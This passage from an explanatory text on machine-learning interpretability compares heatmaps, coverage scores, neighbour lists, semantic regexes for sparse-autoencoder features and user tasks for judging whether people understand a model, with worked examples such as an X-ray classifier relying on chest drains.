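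Boxes on 1,000 photographs would cost $15 at the rate annotators earned in the extreme clicking study. Enough odd-one-out choices to cover every pair of 100 items eight times would cost $66 at the rate annotators earned in the THINGS study. These figures exclude fees, discarded answers and the researchers' time.

| Question | Method | Data needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model rely on a spurious cue? | Coverage scores, followed by removing the suspected cue | Marks on the input and heatmaps | About $15 per 1,000 everyday photographs; much more if experts must mark them | The heatmap is unfaithful, or the cue lies inside the marked region |
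| Will the model generalise as people do? | Neighbour lists or RSA against human judgments | Similarity judgments, plus the model's embeddings or ratings | About $66 for 100 everyday items | Two cues always occur together, or broad categories dominate the score |
| What changed between two versions? | Neighbour lists from both versions | Embeddings of the same items | Little beyond computing time | Random differences between training runs look like real changes |
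| Are the labels wrong or too vague? | Coverage scores for individual labels; abstraction alignment for a whole labelling scheme | Marks on the input, or an existing hierarchy | Mainly experts' time to check the flagged cases | The model has learned the annotators' mistakes, or the hierarchy doesn't suit the task |

It's worth using both kinds of method before claiming that a model reasons like people, or when a hidden shortcut could do serious harm. Researchers should keep the scores separate and choose items in which likely cues don't always occur together. Null calibration won't solve the problem of cues that occur together, because two models that rely on different cues can still agree far more than they would by chance.

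If the results conflict, the first step is to check whether one of them is wrong. A deletion test can show whether the heatmap is faithful, and repeating the similarity analysis with another layer and another set of items can show whether the neighbours are stable. If the conflict remains, the next step is to find or create inputs for which the two explanations predict different answers, such as the chrome cat, whose outline and surface suggest different answers.

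Suppose a model's embeddings group X-rays much as radiologists do, but its heatmaps highlight chest drains. The grouping could come from the drains too. To test this, researchers could digitally remove the drains, and add drains to X-rays of healthy lungs. If the model's diagnoses and the way it groups the edited X-rays depend on the drains, the model is using them as a shortcut, and its human-like grouping was a side effect. If they depend on the lungs, the researchers should look for a fault in the heatmaps.

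## Judging the form in which results are shown

A sound measurement can still be presented in a form people can't use. Suppose researchers edit the chest drains out of X-rays and find that a model relies on the drain in 30% of its diagnoses of a collapsed lung. A radiologist deciding whether to trust one diagnosis needs to know whether it is among the 30%, and a heatmap of that X-ray could help. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs the percentage, because if it received 500 heatmaps instead, someone would have to go through them and count.

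An interpretability representation is the form in which people see a finding about a model, such as a heatmap or a percentage. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call an interpretation relevant only if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they are working on. Simplifying a display doesn't guarantee that insight. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, cite several experiments in which simpler visuals for "end users" were often of no practical use.

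### Three criteria from interface design

Three useful criteria for judging these forms come from research on how people use computers. Beaudouin-Lafon, in *Designing Interaction, not Interfaces* (2004), complained that computers had become about a thousand times more powerful in 20 years while their interfaces had hardly changed. Designers needed better interaction models, which are general accounts of how people work with software. Beaudouin-Lafon proposed judging such a model by three powers:

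- **Descriptive power** is the ability to describe a wide range of existing interfaces.
- **Evaluative power** is the ability to help assess several possible designs.
- **Generative power** is the ability to help designers create new ones.

Beaudouin-Lafon's own model treats parts of an interface as instruments, much like screwdrivers. Designers can use it to describe a scrollbar as an instrument for moving through a document, and to compare instruments, for example by how far each one is from the object it acts on. The model also led to a new design that replaced the usual dialog box with a magnetic guideline, which keeps objects aligned when a user moves it.

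The powers to describe, compare and invent can conflict. Broad principles tend to describe a lot but give designers little help with comparing or inventing. Detailed rules are better for inventing than for describing. A good model doesn't guarantee good designs, just as a good programming language doesn't guarantee good programs.

Suresh and colleagues brought the three powers into interpretability research. Their framework classifies people who need explanations of a model by what they know and what they want to do. To test its descriptive power, they used it to classify the users and needs in 58 papers. It covered nearly all of them, but had no place for the goal of persuading the user. They took evaluative power to mean how well the framework helps researchers compare two points in the range of possibilities. "Comparative power" would be clearer, because people can compare two things without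 deciding which is better. For generative power, they used the framework to think of overlooked users, such as people with no technical training whose experience helps them spot a model's errors.

*Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021) applies the same three powers to a scheme for classifying the content of written chart descriptions. It also evaluates by comparison, in this case comparing which content blind and sighted readers prefer. Both works judge frameworks meant for researchers and designers. Applying the powers to a heatmap or a score extends them beyond both works, because the users are trying to understand a model rather than design something. The generative power of a heatmap or score is how well it prompts these users to think of new questions, explanations or experiments.

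Generative power has nothing to do with generative models such as GPT-4o, and Beaudouin-Lafon explicitly excludes solutions that a computer produces automatically. Descriptive power also differs from what Murdoch and colleagues call descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures the relationships a model has learned. English has enough descriptive power to distinguish "detects wheels" from "detects spokes", but if a model detects spokes, the description "detects wheels" has low descriptive accuracy. A coverage score can be exactly right and still lack the descriptive power to distinguish wheels from spokes.

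### Turning the criteria into tests

Beaudouin-Lafon, Bødker and Mackay (2021), in *Generative Theories of Interaction*, later developed a similar set of three "lenses" for analysing, criticising and constructing technology, with sample questions for each. Questions and tests for interpretability representations might look like this:

| Criterion | Questions | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive power | Which findings can this form express? Which different findings would look the same? | Take pairs of models with known differences and count how many pairs people can tell apart |
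| Comparative power | Can people see how two models differ, or how a model differs from people? | Ask which of two models relies more on the background, and record accuracy and time |
| Generative power | What would people investigate next? | Count the explanations people propose, then run experiments to find out how many are right |

To test descriptive power, researchers need models whose behaviour they already know, such as those Bang and colleagues trained with and without coloured squares. They also need the follow-up experiments to test generative power, because even a meaningless pattern could inspire many explanations.

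### Five ways to show one model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an image classifier recognises dogs as people do, or relies partly on the rooms where people photograph them. The developer could look at the model in five forms:

- **Heatmap:** the dog's face and a cushion behind it are bright.
- **Coverage scores:** IoU is 0.39, ground truth coverage 0.45 and saliency coverage 0.75.
- **Paired neighbour lists:** people's list for "dog" is wolf, fox, coyote, jackal and cat. The model's is sofa, cushion, rug, armchair and cat.
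- **Fitted abstraction graph:** the model puts 75% of its probability on animals and 25% on furniture.
- **Plain-language description of a concept:** "pets in living rooms".

The ratings below are informal judgments. The user studies of these forms used different models and tasks, so they don't provide a direct comparison.

| Form | Descriptive power | Comparative power | Generative power |
|---|---|---|---|
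| Heatmap | Medium: where, but not what the model detected there | Low: one image at a time, by eye | High: suggests what to remove or change |
| Coverage scores | Low: how much overlap, but not where | High: thousands of images on one scale | Low without the images |
| Paired neighbour lists | Medium: which items go together, but not why | High for one item at a time | High: unexpected neighbours call for an explanation |
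| Fitted abstraction graph | Medium: how concepts relate, but only within the chosen hierarchy | High if both sides use the same hierarchy | Medium: unexpected confusions stand out |
| Plain-language description | High: almost anything | Low: one finding can have many wordings | Medium: easy to turn into test cases, but often vague |

Because the cushion is bright in the heatmap, an obvious experiment is to replace it and run the model again. Comparing heatmaps from two models is risky, though, because the same colour can stand for different amounts of importance if the software scales each heatmap to its own brightest pixel.

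The saliency coverage would still be 0.75 if the salient pixels outside the box were on a lead or a watermark instead of a cushion. However, the developer can sort thousands of photographs by this score and look at the worst ones, as the dermatologist did with photographs of skin lesions. Coverage scores and heatmaps therefore work better together.

A developer reading a neighbour list has to work out what the items have in common, and there can be more than one answer. Sofas, cushions and rugs, for example, are all found in living rooms and are all soft. Neighbour lists still have the best evidence of generative power, because people proposed far more theories with Boggust and colleagues' neighbour-list tool than with a programming notebook. The notebook could list neighbours too, so much of the difference probably came from the tool's layout and sorting.

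The fitted graph makes the mixture of animals and furniture easy to see. But WordNet has no group for things found in living rooms, so the developer might mistake a consistent grouping for confusion.

The phrase "pets in living rooms" describes this grouping directly. But if another model's concept is described as "domestic animals indoors", the developer can't tell whether the two models have the same concept. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that the wording of a description depends heavily on the prompt and on which model writes it, and that descriptions are often too broad.

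### A structured language for concepts

A more restricted language could make descriptions easier to compare, provided that it can still express what matters. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed one for the features that sparse autoencoders extract from language models. The name comes from regular expressions, which programmers use to search for patterns of characters, but a semantic regex can also refer to meaning. The team looked through thousands of features and added parts to the language until it could describe all of them:

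| Part | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | Exactly "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |
| Sequence with an optional part | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "A red rose" and "a daisy" |

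The language also has an operator for "or". One feature in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, responds to times followed by "p.m." Its semantic regex is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, and its plain-language description is "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format".

In a semantic regex, symbols stand for exact text and fields stand for categories of meaning, a distinction that a plain label can blur. For example, some of the "coffee" features discussed earlier responded to "cappuccino" only at the fragment "app". Someone writing a semantic regex for such a feature would have to choose between the exact letters and the category of coffee drinks, although they could still choose wrongly.

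**Accuracy.** GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions from the texts that activated each feature most, and the same model then helped to score them. The table gives average scores for GPT-2, where higher is better. "Plain language" is the better of two existing methods:

| Measure | Question | Semantic regex | Plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Do new texts written from the description activate the feature? | 0.68 | 0.70 |
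| Detection | Does the description separate texts that activate the feature from random ones? | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Purity | Do the texts that match the description really activate the feature? | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Faithfulness | Does the description fit what GPT-2 writes when researchers strengthen the feature? | 0.37 | 0.52 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language. Their results support this for clarity, but the better plain-language method was clearly ahead on purity and faithfulness. The same pattern held for two sets of features from a newer model, Gemma-2-2B. The comparison may have put semantic regexes at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o-mini had to learn the regex language from a short explanation and saw only 10 texts per feature, compared with 20 for the better plain-language method. Semantic regexes still scored lower on purity when a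 more capable model, GPT-4o, wrote them (0.74 against 0.86).

Semantic regexes had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the better plain-language method and 55 for the other. They were also more consistent. When the team generated five descriptions of the same GPT-2 feature from different samples of text, the semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 0% for the better plain-language method and 12.2% for the other.

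Consistent descriptions make it easier to find features with the same function. For example, two Gemma features in different layers both responded to the word "Advertisement". Their plain-language descriptions were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but their semantic regexes were identical. Consistency doesn't imply accuracy, though, since describing every feature as "text" would be perfectly consistent. And with consistency at 33.6%, two different semantic regexes will often describe the same feature, so comparing the wording alone would miss many matches.

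**Patterns across layers.** Researchers can also count the parts of a description written in a structured language. Boggust and colleagues generated semantic regexes for 1,000 features in each layer of the models. In later layers, the regexes had more parts on average, and more of those parts were fields. This fits earlier evidence that later layers represent more complex and abstract patterns.

However, the counts describe the regexes and only indirectly the features. When a feature responds to several unrelated things, its regex can become a long, incoherent list of alternatives. An increase in length could therefore mean that later features respond to more unrelated things, rather than that they are more sophisticated. The growing share of fields is better evidence of abstraction, because making a list longer doesn't by itself raise the proportion of categories in it.

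The team also tested how well 24 AI experts from their own organisation understood semantic regexes and plain-language descriptions. They chose 12 varied GPT-2 features for which both descriptions were accurate, so the study mainly compared their form. Each person saw semantic regexes for three features and plain-language descriptions for three others. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation from the three phrases minus the activation from the near miss.

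People did at least as well with semantic regexes as with plain-language descriptions on 9 of the 12 features. Everyone who saw the semantic regex for "p.m." included "p.m." in their phrases, while one person who read the plain-language description wrote about evening times and left it out. The plain-language description of a feature for "expected to" mentioned predictions about the future. One participant took this literally and offered, as a near miss, a sentence that contained "expected to" but made no prediction, and that sentence strongly activated the feature.

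Plain language was much better for two features. One responded to days of the week within full sentences. Many people who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The plain-language version mentioned "specific events" and led people to write longer phrases. The other feature responded to names such as Taylor Swift. `[:field musician:]` describes it poorly because people could think "guitarist" would activate it too.

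The overall result is encouraging but weak. Only about six people saw each description. If the two forms were equally good and never tied, semantic regexes would still win on at least nine of the 12 features about 7% of the time, and the actual count of nine includes ties. The examples are more useful than the total because they show how each form misleads people. Extra words can suggest conditions that don't exist, and short patterns can leave out real ones.

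### Testing what people understand

A representation can have all three powers and still be wrong. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps can express as much and prompt as many ideas as any others, yet they look much the same for a trained network as for one with random weights. Plain-language descriptions have the same weakness. Feldhus and Kopf conclude that explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. In an early project they review, GPT-4 described 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for how well another model could predict the neuron's activity from them.

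User tasks can provide some of the missing evidence if the model's behaviour determines the right answer. In the study of semantic regexes, people who believed a false description would have written phrases that failed to activate the feature. Asking them whether the description was helpful would not have revealed that it was false.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a task of this kind for models that turn a short list of numbers into an image or graph. The user sees a target picture beside the model's current output and moves a slider for each number until the two match closely enough. This is easy if each slider changes one thing, such as size or position, but the user may have to use trial and error if every slider changes several things at once.

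The researchers tested the task on models whose understandability they already knew. In one model, each slider controlled one property, such as the size or rotation of a shape. An ordinary autoencoder had learned its own numbers, which mixed these properties together, and a variational autoencoder had partly separated them. For each type of picture, 15 people used all three models. They could skip a problem after about 30 seconds of trying. The table shows the share of problems they solved:

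| Pictures | One property per slider | Partly separated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 75% | 51% | 15% |
| Lines combined with waves | 83% | 63% | 34% |

A simpler quiz did not reliably distinguish the models. People saw a picture and guessed whether one of its hidden numbers was low, medium or high, using sample pictures for each level. In one version with lines and waves, they were right 81% of the time for the mixed model and only 65% for the understandable one. Interviews suggested this was because people matched the pictures by eye without working out what the number meant, and because some questions about the understandable model were nearly impossible. For example, a shape rotated by almost 360 degrees looks like one that hasn't been rotated. People's confidence and self-reported understanding were almost the same for every model, so these ratings wouldn't have distinguished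 the models either.

Reconstruction, too, measures more than understanding. One participant adjusted the mixed model's sliders and watched whether the match improved. Mixed sliders are also harder to use, even for someone who knows exactly what each one does. The large differences in the table therefore reflect both how well people understood the models and how easy the models were to control.

To compare forms of display, researchers would have to keep the model the same and change what people see. They could give one group heatmaps of the dog classifier, another group neighbour lists, and a third group plain-language descriptions. Everyone would then predict the model's answers for new photographs, including a dog on a beach and an empty sofa. A dog on a sofa would be less informative, because the model would probably answer "dog" whether it relied on the dog or the room. Participants could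 also predict another person's answers. If they correctly predicted when the model and the person would differ, they would have learned from the display where the model's reasoning departs from human reasoning.

Researchers can also ask participants to describe a feature in their own words instead of making predictions. Colin and colleagues used CLIP to score each description by its similarity to the images that activate the feature. Free descriptions let people mention things the researchers didn't think to ask about, but the score also depends on how well CLIP matches text with images.

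Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from such artificial tasks. Suresh and colleagues point to evidence that people study an explanation more carefully when the task forces them to, so results may not carry over to ordinary work. They prefer studies in which experts do realistic tasks, and suggest that medical students could sometimes stand in for doctors because they have learned the same theory. Responding to a similar argument, Ross and colleagues say that people can do well on a realistic task without understanding the model, and that researchers often have no access to the real task.

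A prediction task could test whether radiologists know when the X-ray model will rely on a drain. A study with simulated patients could then test whether they use that knowledge to overrule the model's mistakes.
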